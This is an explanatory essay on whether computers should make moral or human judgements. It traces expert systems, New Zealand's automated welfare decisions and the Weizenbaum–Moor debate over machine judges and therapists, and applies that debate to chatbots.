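# Should computers give expert judgement on moral questions, and why do people trust them?

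## What is the dispute about, and what are its terms?

Since the 1970s, philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, lawmakers have argued over whether computers should give expert judgement on moral questions. The restriction thesis is the view that computers should have only technical roles and no part in moral or human judgement. A technical role is work on facts, calculation and prediction, where someone else sets the aims. A moral judgement is about what ought to happen, or how to weigh the interests of the people affected. Psychologists have studied how far people trust and follow such computers, which is a separate question from how good the computers are.

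### A benefit and a birthday

The definitions are harder to apply than they look. In late May 2026 New Zealand's Parliament passed a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development automate far more of its decisions about welfare benefits, including one made when a dependent child turns 18. Suppose a mother's benefit counts her son as a dependent child, and he is about to turn 18 but is still at school. According to Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), a notice from the ministry's benefits service, the service contacts her 25 working days before the birthday and asks her to confirm that he is still in education and financially dependent on her. If she does not supply the information, the system removes him from her payments.

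The Ministry of Social Development's official statement on the bill, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". Her payment may shrink, or stop if she no longer qualifies without him. She can challenge the decision, and a person must then review it.

The boy's date of birth and whether a reply has arrived are clearly technical matters. Whether he is financially independent is less clearly so, since somebody has to apply a legal phrase to a teenager who may have a part-time job. Whether a household should lose money because a letter went unanswered is a moral question, and answering it means weighing the hardship of families who missed the letter against public money spent on young people who have left school. Previously caregivers had no duty to confirm anything at this point. Now it is up to them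 to respond, and the ministry expects the new procedure to save about NZ$20.5 million over five years.

Parliament made that choice and the program only applies it, so a defender of the system can call the program's role technical. But seeing that a rule fits a case badly is also a moral judgement. An official with the same file might have noticed that the mother was in hospital and telephoned. When the program replaces the official, nobody makes that judgement, at least until the mother complains.

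The Ministry of Social Development's budget fact sheet, *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes*, rules out automation for decisions that involve discretion but permits it for stopping a client's benefit. The two are consistent because a decision can require no discretion and still take away a family's income. CCS Disability Action, the country's largest disability support organisation, would instead set the limit by what is at stake, as the title of its *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) shows. It also objects that the ministry itself decides which cases are simple. That objection has some force, because the law allows automation of "any decision" under the provisions it covers, which is much broader than the practice the ministry describes.

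### Hand-written rules and language models

Headlines such as 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) call the New Zealand system AI. It runs on fixed rules, as the first expert systems did, and has little in common with ChatGPT. An expert system is a program meant to give the judgement of a human specialist. Researchers first used the term for programs built from hand-written rules.

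*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter about a medical program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, describes two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, mostly of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is the procedure that chains the rules together. It can run forwards, from the known facts to whatever follows from them, or backwards, from a question to the facts that would settle it. (The if-then form is very old. The chapter cites Babylonian omen tablets, catalogued by about 650 BC, on which a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will prevail over his adversary.)

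Welfare law suits this format, because much of it already consists of conditions. In April 1986 a team at Imperial College London began to turn the rules for Supplementary Benefit, the British payment for people whose needs no other benefit covered, into a program. Two people new to the work wrote the first version in about two months, as Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues report in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*. It ran to some 450 clauses and, by their estimate, covered about 90 per cent of the relevant legislation. One regulation excuses carers from having to be available for work. Simplified, and with a definition from the officials' handbook added, it comes to two rules:

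- If X regularly and substantially cares for Y, and Y is severely disabled, then X need not be available for work.
- If Y is entitled to Attendance Allowance, then Y is severely disabled.

Suppose a clerk wants to know whether a woman who looks after her father must be available for work. The program works backwards, starting from the first rule, whose conclusion would answer the question, and checking that rule's conditions one at a time. One condition concerns the father's disability, which the second rule covers, so the clerk checks his benefit record and finds that he is entitled to the allowance. No further rule covers the other condition, so the program prompts the clerk to enter whether she cares for him regularly and substantially. The clerk types yes. The program then returns the conclusion that she need not be available for work, and it can display the rules and answers that led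 to that conclusion.

The contestable part of this was deciding what counts as "substantially", which no record settles. The clerk decided and typed in the answer, and the program drew its conclusion from that. Bench-Capon and colleagues handled undefined terms, such as "hard to heat" when applied to a home, partly in this way, as data for the user to supply. Many lists in the regulations also end with a catch-all for circumstances "analogous" to those listed. On their reading, this leaves the officer some discretion, within limits set by earlier cases.

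A language model contains no such list of rules. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights until it predicts well how a passage continues, and then train it further towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. Chatbots run on models of this kind and answer in ordinary language. Given the case of the woman and her father, a language model can interpret "substantially" itself, whereas the older program relied on the clerk to do so. It will also respond when asked whether she *ought* to give up her job to look after him, a question that no benefit rule covers.

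A language model can also offer reasons, but these are more generated text and need not match the computation behind its answer. The rules an expert system displays are the ones it used to compute its answer. Blay Whitby, a philosopher of computing, noted in *On Computable Morality* (2011), well before ChatGPT, that conventional rule-based systems may also be more predictable than other kinds of AI.

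### How much of the decision goes to the machine

Saying that a computer "judges" a case doesn't specify how much control it has. The term "expert system" is also ambiguous on this point. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that it covers both a program that is expert at a task and one that advises somebody else who has the task. We can distinguish five roles, from the least control to the most.

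1. **Supplying facts.** The program shows the clerk that the father is entitled to Attendance Allowance.
2. **Predicting.** In Nevada a program gives potential errors in food-aid cases a risk score, so that workers can begin with the likeliest mistakes, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026). In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies claims for review, while staff make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).
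3. **Recommending.** The program proposes a course of action, and a person takes it or leaves it. The medical program MYCIN did this with drugs. Michigan's software for food aid, which flags possible errors before a caseworker approves a case, sits somewhere between predicting and recommending.
4. **Deciding subject to human override.** The output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The New Zealand birthday rule belongs here.
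5. **Deciding without override.** Nobody can reverse the output, or not in time. The philosopher James Moor gave an imaginary example in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979): computers that drive cars so much more safely than people do that the accident rate soars whenever a human takes over.

A program's role depends more on how it is set up and used than on its code. The Imperial College team wanted to find out whether one set of clauses could serve several practical systems, such as one that helps clerks assess claims and another that advises claimants, though it was not yet building such a system. The team also described a third, which would compare the clerk's own assessment with the rules and point out disagreements for the clerk to resolve.

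Override is the hardest term in the list to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* contrasts open-loop systems, which recommend, with closed-loop systems, which act on their own decisions without human oversight. Many arrangements fall in between. The entry credits the philosopher Arthur Kuflik with distinguishing the power to override a computer case by case from the power to override it through periodic reviews. New Zealand uses a mixture of arrangements. Staff must look first at some files, such as those where a client has declared no change in certain circumstances for three years running, but in other cases a person gets involved only when the client challenges the result.

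So two people can both endorse the restriction thesis and disagree about nearly every actual system. If the thesis forbids computers even to recommend, no chatbot may answer a question about right and wrong, even for a user who is free to ignore the answer. If it forbids them only to decide, the chatbot is allowed but the birthday rule is not. If it forbids only decisions that cannot be overridden, the birthday rule is allowed too. That last version may still not help the mother much because, as CCS Disability Action points out, a right to challenge a decision is of little help to someone without the support or capacity to use it. Moor drew his line by subject matter instead, and would have barred computers only from deciding what our basic goals and values should be.

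Prediction is technical work by definition, but somebody has to choose what to predict, so a line drawn just above prediction may not be safe. A finance commentator whom Blake quotes observed that the main American error rate for food aid leaves out people who qualify and wrongly get nothing. A state could improve its figures while an eligible family goes without grocery money. A risk score designed around that rate would leave out the same people.

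### Ability, permission and acceptance

People who argue about moral judgement by computers tend to confuse three questions: whether a machine can judge well, whether anyone should let it, and whether people will accept its judgement.

Michigan provides a clear example of the first objection, which is about competence. An earlier system there for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, it found that 93 per cent involved no fraud. A more accurate program would answer this objection, but it would not satisfy somebody who thinks a machine should *never* decide whether a disabled person keeps an income. People who hold this second view often argue from examples of the first kind, which leaves them with little argument when the error rate falls.

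Moor distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. A good record therefore does not by itself give a computer authority. A poor record does not always rule out giving it authority either, because Moor thought it could be right to hand over some boring or dangerous work to spare people from doing it, even if the computer did it less competently.

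Whitby's chapter likewise separates "Can it be done" from "Should it be done?", and opens with the third question, whether humanity is ready or willing to accept machines as moral advisers. Only evidence about people can answer the third question. People may accept a bad adviser or reject a good one, so their reaction doesn't show whether the adviser is good.

Acceptance can itself mean two things. Stated trust is how trustworthy people *say* an adviser is. Reliance is how far their answers or actions move towards the advice they receive. Imagine two caseworkers, Ana and Ben, who each put the chance that a claim contains an error at 20 per cent. Both then see the program's estimate, 60 per cent. A common measure of reliance divides the distance a person moves by the distance to the advice:

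reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Ana has told a survey that she trusts the program 2 out of 7. She revises her estimate to 50, which gives (50 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.75. Ben gave it 6 out of 7 and moves to 25, a reliance of 0.125. The survey puts Ben well ahead, and yet the program has far more influence on Ana's work. (On a moral question there may be no number to move, but a researcher can still count how many people change their verdict after hearing the advice.)

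Ana's reliance is what matters for the claimant. It also matters for the restriction thesis, because a human override protects nobody if the official always follows the computer's output. Moor already worried in 1979 that even immediate users "may take the computer's word too uncritically".

### From ELIZA to chatbots

According to Lucas, in *Expert Systems*, work began at Stanford in 1965 on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists determine the structure of molecules and one of the first to be called an "expert system". A year later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Its users' reactions disturbed him. MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s, and the term "expert system" came into general use around 1975. In 1976 Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book against handing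 human judgement to computers. Moor's paper appeared in 1979. By 1985 students could read the paper and an excerpt from Weizenbaum's book in one anthology. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* goes through its contents.

Expert systems were the dominant form of applied AI throughout the 1980s, according to IEEE's *Expert Systems*. The computer columnist David Tebbutt (1988) listed advising British benefit claimants and finding faults in car engines among their uses. In *Expert systems present a moral maze* (1989), he warned computer dealers that they would probably end up installing such programs, and asked when, if ever, one should be allowed to act on its own decisions. Whitby's *Computing Machinery and Morality* (2007) added systems that gave ethical advice to medical professionals.

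Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an institution had usually chosen the program, the topic and the users. After that, anyone could put a moral question to a machine at home, in their own words, without going through a clerk or physician. The older technology is still in use. New Zealand's ministry uses no generative AI in its automated decisions, and fixed rules will stop the mother's payment.

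## Why did Joseph Weizenbaum say computers ought not to judge people?

Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds. He accepted that a computer might reach correct verdicts about defendants and patients, but argued that nobody ought to ask a computer for such verdicts. He came to this view in the ten years after he wrote ELIZA, a program he knew was simple but that other people took much more seriously than he did.

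### How ELIZA produced its replies

Users of ELIZA typed sentences in ordinary English on a typewriter connected to a shared computer at MIT, and the machine typed replies. The program's best-known set of rules, a script called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world (Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

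Weizenbaum (1966) described how the program works. It scans the sentence from left to right for keywords, and if it finds more than one, it uses the one with the highest rank. It cuts the text at commas and full stops so that it works on only a single phrase. Each keyword has patterns for splitting a phrase into parts, and each pattern has templates for building a reply from those parts.

If a user types "It seems that you hate me", the keyword "you" leads to a pattern that matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The pattern splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template puts the third part between "What makes you think I" and "you", so the typewriter prints "What makes you think I hate you". The rule copies "hate" unchanged, and it would turn "It seems that you laminate me" into "What makes you think I laminate you" in the same way.

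When the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or, under certain conditions, reuses something the user typed earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a young woman types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there. Because she had mentioned the boyfriend near the start, the question looks like the insight of a therapist who has been listening for a connection.

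Weizenbaum wrote the paper partly to spoil this effect. He hoped readers would think less of the program once they knew how it worked, and said that few programs ever needed such a reevaluation more.

### The reactions that alarmed Weizenbaum

The explanation did little good. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but when she started typing to it herself, she asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares his 1967 and 1976 accounts of this and notes that later writers have often treated the secretary and the young woman in the published conversation as the same person. That conversation is probably not an exact transcript, because the woman hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965 and with her mother in the published one.

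Weizenbaum concluded that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's wish for privacy is weak evidence for that. By his own 1967 account, she knew she was talking to a machine, and people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The incident does suggest that people will confide in a machine even when they know what it is, which was enough to make machine therapy a practical question.

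Some psychiatrists had already taken up the idea of therapy by computer. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed it in February 1966. Kenneth Colby was a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum for a while. In a passage quoted by The New Yorker (2023), he and his colleagues estimated that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. The human therapist would remain and "would become a much more efficient man".

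This shocked Weizenbaum more than the secretary had. He had assumed that one person can help another with emotional problems only by sharing in the experience of them, largely through empathy. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him asking the profession how a psychiatrist pictures his patient if he sees himself as "an information processor following rules". He was also annoyed that people hailed ELIZA as a general solution to getting computers to understand language, since he had argued that none was possible.

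### The argument of 1976

Weizenbaum digresses often in *Computer Power and Human Reason* and does not lay out his argument step by step. His case against machine judges and therapists, put in order, is roughly as follows.

1. Deciding is different from choosing. Calculation can produce a decision, but a choice takes judgement.
2. However intelligent a computer becomes, it remains alien to human concerns, because it has not lived a human life.
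3. Even its correct verdicts about people therefore rest on bases that no human being should accept.
4. Judging people demands wisdom, and nobody should give a task that demands wisdom to a machine that has none.
5. To treat someone as less than a whole person is to dehumanise them, and putting a machine in the place of a judge or therapist does this.
6. So computers ought not to judge people, even if they can do it correctly.

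Suppose a program calculates from the sentencing guidelines that an offence carries four to six years, and from the offender's record that five is usual. In Weizenbaum's terms, the program has decided. He thought "judgement" was the wrong word for this because the calculation could have only one outcome. Whether to show mercy to a man who stole to pay for his daughter's operation is, in the same terms, a choice. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Just Tech's short guide to Weizenbaum's book of the same name, explains that human judgement differs because it can take account of non-mathematical things, such as emotions.

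Weizenbaum's claim that computers are alien is about where knowledge comes from. He argued that people know some things only because they have a human body, and other things only because other people have treated them as human beings. He thought any description of such knowledge in symbols loses something essential for some human purposes. He accepted that a computer might learn from experience, but argued that its experience would be so different from ours that its intelligence, however great, would be foreign to a certain range of human affairs.

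In the passage that Moor criticised, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be "correct" (his quotation marks). His third premise, from the same passage, is that computers would reach these conclusions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

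A better program would therefore not have satisfied Weizenbaum. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, attacked the book in a review called *An Unreasonable Book*. In a draft, he interpreted its first main point as that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said so. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. The limits he meant were, in the book's words, "statable only in terms of oughts".

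The fourth premise fits this position badly. As Berry (2024) quotes it in *Judging Computation*, the premise is that we do not *now* know how to make computers wise, so we ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. On that wording, the ban would end once somebody built a wise machine, so a permanent ban has to rest on the other premises. Yet elsewhere in his book Weizenbaum wrote that the matter has nothing to do with "what computers can or cannot be made to do". In an early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's view was hard to pin down because he would make an extreme statement and later contradict it, and the complaint is fair here.

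### Can an outsider judge?

Moor replied that the claim that computers are alien "confuses lack of information with lack of competence". A doctor from outside may treat the members of a remote tribe better than anyone in the tribe can. A computer may likewise be very good at making decisions about bacterial infections, though it never has one. Moor thought there may be reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, but that nothing in principle stops an *informed* outsider from being competent.

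Moor's medical examples favour his argument, because a doctor can choose the right drug without knowing what the patient's life is like, whereas a therapist can hardly help a patient without knowing this. But Moor only needed to show that a competent outsider was possible, because Weizenbaum had said that an outsider's bases for judgement *must* be inappropriate to the setting. Moor was right that Weizenbaum had not justified ruling out that possibility in advance. Moor's reply doesn't refute the idea that a computer lacks some human knowledge, but it does show that bad verdicts don't necessarily follow. Weizenbaum's conclusion, however, never depended on computers giving bad verdicts.

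McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, took Weizenbaum to be saying that computers cannot understand humans because their experience is different. He offered people who are deaf and blind as a counterexample, since they develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everybody else's. If they can do this without so much of ordinary experience, perhaps a computer can too.

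McCarthy's example of deaf-blind people shows that understanding can survive the loss of two senses, but it is weaker evidence against Weizenbaum's claim that a computer would lack the knowledge that comes from having a hand and from being treated as a human being. Helen Keller, the best-known case, had both sources of knowledge, because she learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her palm. McCarthy would have needed an example of someone who came to understand people without either source, and no human being fits that description.

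Moor's paper partly answers Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing, though Moor was arguing against people who deny that computers make decisions at all. He described Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights with experience until it beat a champion. Moor saw no reason to deny that the program made decisions merely because it used a formula, since a person could in principle play the same way. So calculation can include investigating and weighing options, which is more than Weizenbaum's talk of flipping coins suggests. But the program did not determine whether winning at checkers was a worthwhile goal. If choosing means settling what to aim at, Weizenbaum's distinction stands, and Moor himself did not want computers to decide basic goals.

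### What is wrong with the computer's reasons?

Moor also pointed out that "bases" is ambiguous. Weizenbaum could have meant the computer's inner workings or the justifications it gives for its decisions.

If Weizenbaum meant inner workings, it is hard to see why they should matter so much. We routinely accept that other people are competent because we have seen how they perform, without knowing what goes on inside their heads. Moor thought it doesn't help either to ask whether a computer uses the same basis as a human, since the answer depends on how we describe what each does. The checkers program looks ahead as a human player does, but unlike a human it scores positions with a formula.

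If Weizenbaum meant justifications, they can be examined. Some decisions have clear standards. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, and if you keep winning, nobody cares about your reasons. Sentencing and psychiatric judgement have what Moor called fuzzy standards. It is often hard to say whether a decision is correct, so the reasons matter a great deal. A computer might conceivably give excellent reasons, even "a superb philosophical theory of justice". Moor conceded that this may never happen, but objected that Weizenbaum had written "always and necessarily" without showing any necessity.

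This seems decisive against the premise as Weizenbaum worded it. In 1979 Moor could also point to MYCIN, which displayed the same rules it used to produce its advice, so his two senses of "bases" more or less coincided. With a language model the two can differ, so someone could find a chatbot's stated reasons impeccable and still not know what its verdict was based on. Weizenbaum's worry is therefore harder to dismiss for a language model than it was for MYCIN. But he wanted an objection that nothing could answer, and better knowledge of the model's inner workings would answer this one.

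Moor did not consider a third reading. Weizenbaum wrote that some problems confront human beings and can never confront a machine. A judge who sends a man to prison could, in other circumstances, be sent there himself, and he knows roughly what he is imposing. Perhaps the unacceptable basis is that the verdict comes from something to which prison means nothing. On this reading good reasons don't help, because the complaint is about who gives them. But the third premise then adds very little to the second, and Weizenbaum still needs to explain why a judge's own vulnerability should matter to a defendant who has received a fair sentence for sound reasons.

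In 1972, in a passage Berry quotes, Weizenbaum also complained that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", leaving people no basis for challenging it. Moor agreed that responsibility was the real root of the concern about dehumanisation. But this is an argument for keeping some person answerable for the verdict, which a court could do while still using the machine.

### Whole persons and untreated patients

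Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on DENDRAL and MYCIN, summarized Weizenbaum's argument as two premises and a conclusion in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to make computers deal with human affairs.

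Buchanan saw that the first of these is the morally important one. Even if computers will never understand us fully, that doesn't settle whether we may sometimes use them in place of people. The answer depends on what it means to treat somebody as less than a whole person, which the book largely leaves to the reader. Buchanan also noted that we sometimes *want* to be treated as less than whole persons. Ballot papers carry no names and examiners mark scripts without knowing whose they are, and nobody feels dehumanised by either.

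Weizenbaum called his principle "simply a statement of fact", but his example of the surgeon explains it better. He accepted that surgeons need some psychological distance from a patient to cut into living flesh. He condemned surgeons who never give up that distance and end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He thought it was even worse to put patients in a position that encourages them to see themselves as objects, and he feared that therapy by computer necessarily does this.

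So Buchanan's voting example doesn't refute a narrower version of the principle, that treating people impersonally is harmful when it changes how they see themselves. But this version is partly an empirical claim, which is a problem for Weizenbaum because some people might come away from a therapy program feeling like objects and others might not.

When McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to a debate, one of the questions he proposed was whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the usual medical precautions for testing efficacy and side effects. He thought it was too early to work on such a program and had no candidate to defend. The two men had already argued over the word "cure". Weizenbaum had written that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses in the process. McCarthy answered that an operation that destroys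 essential parts of the personality doesn't cure anybody. By that standard, a therapy program that left its patients thinking of themselves as machines would fail its trial, and the harm Weizenbaum objected to would be one of the side effects to test for.

A trial can detect harm to the patients in it, but not the other harm Weizenbaum had in mind, which was to "human culture". This harm was that people in general would come to think of a human being as the sort of thing a machine can look after. McCarthy's proposal does not refute this part of his case, but mostly because the claim is so hard to test. Weizenbaum called it a belief and said that one might disagree with it.

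Colby's defence was more practical. McCorduck (2020), who worked at Stanford at the time, recalls his argument in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. Patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month at best, so a program they could use at any time was better, whatever its drawbacks. When Weizenbaum objected that humans should be the ones to listen to other humans' troubles, Colby replied that nobody was available to listen. He answered the charge of dehumanisation by arguing that herding thousands of people into hospitals was what dehumanised them, and that computers might help to undo this.

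McCorduck had watched Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, sit down at Colby's program, mention that he was tired from travelling, and end up confiding his worries about his wife and children. She took Colby's side. (She also suspected that Weizenbaum "turned to moralizing" because nobody had listened to his claim that Colby had stolen his program. The two of them were enemies by the time she wrote this, and a bad motive would not make the argument wrong.)

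Colby's reply disputes whether the conclusion follows from the premises about computers, without disputing the premises. Even if machine therapy treats people as less than whole, leaving them alone in a ward may do so to a greater degree. Anyone defending an absolute ban has to explain why the lesser wrong is forbidden when the greater one is the only alternative. For an answer, Weizenbaum could have drawn on his claim, quoted in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, that computers had arrived just in time to prop up institutions that might otherwise have been radically renovated. In Colby's hospitals, this would mean that a cheap program lets a state go on not hiring therapists. That worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction about state budgets and does little for a patient who needs to talk to somebody this week.

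Colby's argument is also limited, because it supports machine therapy only for people who would otherwise get no therapy.

### Who decides where the line goes?

Buchanan also objected to how Weizenbaum decided which research to renounce. Weizenbaum named two kinds. The first was work the mere thought of which should disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and he included machine substitutes for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" in this category. The second was work with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Buchanan replied that the second category would cover almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century. Anyone with a smartphone can now dictate a message to it, which suggests how much the rule would have excluded, though Weizenbaum might not have regretted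 this, since he expected governments to use speech recognition for snooping.

People differ in what disgusts them. Weizenbaum admitted that his judgements had no moral force except on himself. The education writer Stephen Downes considers this the weaker part of an otherwise eloquent case. McCarthy asked how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. Buchanan was more worried that Weizenbaum seemed to resent having to give reasons at all. Buchanan argued that if scientists stop or continue research because of an inner voice, the public and its representatives have no basis for an informed decision.

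Buchanan proposed making programs easier to question. He argued that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override it, and that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning. This assumes that managers will stay willing, which Buchanan didn't show. Weizenbaum never published an answer. In a message that September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that the review was "sufficiently deep" to deserve a careful reply, but that he would not find the time to write one.

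### The argument applied to chatbots

Weizenbaum's readers today tend to start from ELIZA. The New Republic compares his secretary with OpenAI's head of safety, who posted about an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode on stress and work-life balance. She wrote that she "felt heard & warm" and that she had never tried therapy but supposed this was probably what it was.

The comparison fits the user's feelings better than it fits the program. ELIZA copied the word "hate" from one sentence into another. A language model can connect what someone says about her job with what she said about her sleep ten minutes earlier, and give advice that bears on both. So someone who finds its replies relevant isn't under the illusion that ELIZA's users may have had. Weizenbaum's 1976 argument is more useful here than his anecdote because he meant it to apply to a machine of any intelligence.

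Weizenbaum's claim about alien knowledge applies surprisingly well to language models. They are still outsiders, but their training text includes so much writing about grief, prison, marriage and other parts of life that they are far better informed than anything Moor could have pointed to. Yet text is a symbolic description, and Weizenbaum claimed that such descriptions always leave something out. Whether the omission affects the advice is a question about performance, so a critic who relies on that effect has gone back to arguing about competence.

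Berry says that ChatGPT produces a computed decision and does not exercise judgement as we think of it in humans. He suggests a new use for the word "uncomputable", to describe issues that a society considers inappropriate for computation, whether or not a machine could handle them. Like Weizenbaum's argument, this is about what computers ought to do, but it doesn't rely on private disgust, because a society can at least argue about which issues to include. The definition doesn't specify which issues those should be.

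Joshua Pauling, a headmaster and Lutheran vicar, applies the argument to AI companions in his essay for Front Porch Republic. He cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 31 per cent of the American teenagers who use such companions found talking to them at least as satisfying as talking to people. Pauling thinks Weizenbaum's answer still stands, because people liking a thing does not show that it ought to exist. His logic is right, but Colby would have wanted to know how many of those teenagers had anybody else to talk to.

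Weizenbaum went further than any of these readers in a remark to McCarthy. The book had said, roughly, that anyone with enough self-knowledge can work out how to act without asking. McCarthy found this menacing and expected would-be priests to judge who qualified. Weizenbaum answered that he had meant the opposite: "I don't believe people need 'expert' guidance on moral questions." If he is right, a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is making a mistake, and she would make the same mistake by asking a professor of ethics.

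## Are there decisions a competent computer should still never make?

Weizenbaum held that computers should be kept out of moral matters, however capable they are. Moor argued that nobody can sensibly keep a decision from computers without first finding out how well they make it, and that a question about values remains even if they make it very well. His 1979 paper rejects three broad prohibitions that most people would find more natural, and ends with a single, narrower one that he considers permanent.

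### Do computers decide anything?

One objection to prohibiting some computer decisions is that computers never make decisions at all. Moor answered it by separating two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it means only arriving at a choice, as you do when a magician asks you to pick any card. In the broad sense, it includes investigating the possible courses of action and weighing them. Samuel's checkers program makes decisions in both senses, while a tossed coin does so in the narrow sense at most.

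Moor also denied that deciding has to be conscious. People often choose food or clothes with no idea why, and a driver in heavy traffic can make many complex decisions while thinking about something else. These examples show that a conscious being can make some decisions unconsciously, but a critic could still deny that something with no consciousness at all makes decisions. This objection matters little, because Moor cared about the word for a practical reason: handing over decisions means handing over control. A program that stops a family's benefit controls the money whether or not we say that it "decided".

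Moor thinks that how well a computer can do a given intellectual task is essentially an empirical question, to be settled by evidence rather than by abstract argument. In 1979 he thought that for most tasks nobody knew whether computers would ever match people. Logicians have proved that no computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running, but people seem to have the same limitation. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would "in the visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought there was too little evidence for either view.

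To illustrate how far computers lagged behind people, he made a pun about Christopher Columbus having "global recognition" and remarked that computers are not good punsters. A chatbot can now explain that pun. This counts against his assessment of the computers of 1979 but supports his method, since he expected evidence to settle such questions. He also observed that DENDRAL, a chemistry program, was as good as the best human experts at identifying molecules from certain families, but at novice level or worse in most of chemistry. That observation has held up better. It implies that a company that shows its model can pass law exams hasn't yet shown that the model can sentence people competently.

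### Horses and grades

Moor accepted two kinds of evidence from a computer's performance: its record of decisions and the justifications it gives for them. Which matters more depends on the standards for the decision.

Where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of correct decisions is usually enough to establish competence. Excellent reasons don't make up for repeated losses, and reasons become important only if the record is missing or nobody trusts it. The record also has to be long and varied. Moor was impressed that Samuel's program had beaten a champion, but he wanted many more games against different opponents before he considered its competence established.

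Grading has fuzzy standards, since nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given. But if a student complains about a C, the professor can reply that the essay never answers the question, and anyone can read the essay and check. (Moor's students often told him that they would prefer a computer judge if they were innocent and a human judge if they were guilty, according to Moor and Endicott (1991), in *Computing and the Ring of Invisibility*. They seem to have expected accuracy about the facts from the computer, and hoped for mercy from the human.)

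Moor used MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, as evidence that a computer can meet fuzzy standards of competence. It had over 200 rules and could justify both its questions and its conclusions, so a physician could check its competence without knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapies acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. The experts disagreed among themselves about some cases, as Moor noted, so that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have accepted one another's recommendations.

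Both parts of the test have problems. A track record covers only the situations that have come up. *Computers in Control* (1999), by the University of Vermont philosopher Arthur Kuflik, describes a software module of just 100 lines that had 38 million possible paths. It also describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American missile warning system indicated with 99.9 per cent certainty that the country was under massive Soviet attack. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should act. Moor himself came to share the worry, writing in 1991 that even after reading every instruction in a large program we can't be certain how it will function. His example was AT&T's long-distance network, which a single faulty command among two million had shut down for hours the year before.

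Scott Robbins is a more radical critic of the fuzzy half. According to Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, he concluded in his doctoral thesis on machine learning and counterterrorism that we must not delegate to AI decisions that require an explanation, such as accusing someone of fraud. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he argues that machines should not make evaluations at all. His reasons are that nobody can say how effective a machine is at evaluating, and that we judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot provide.

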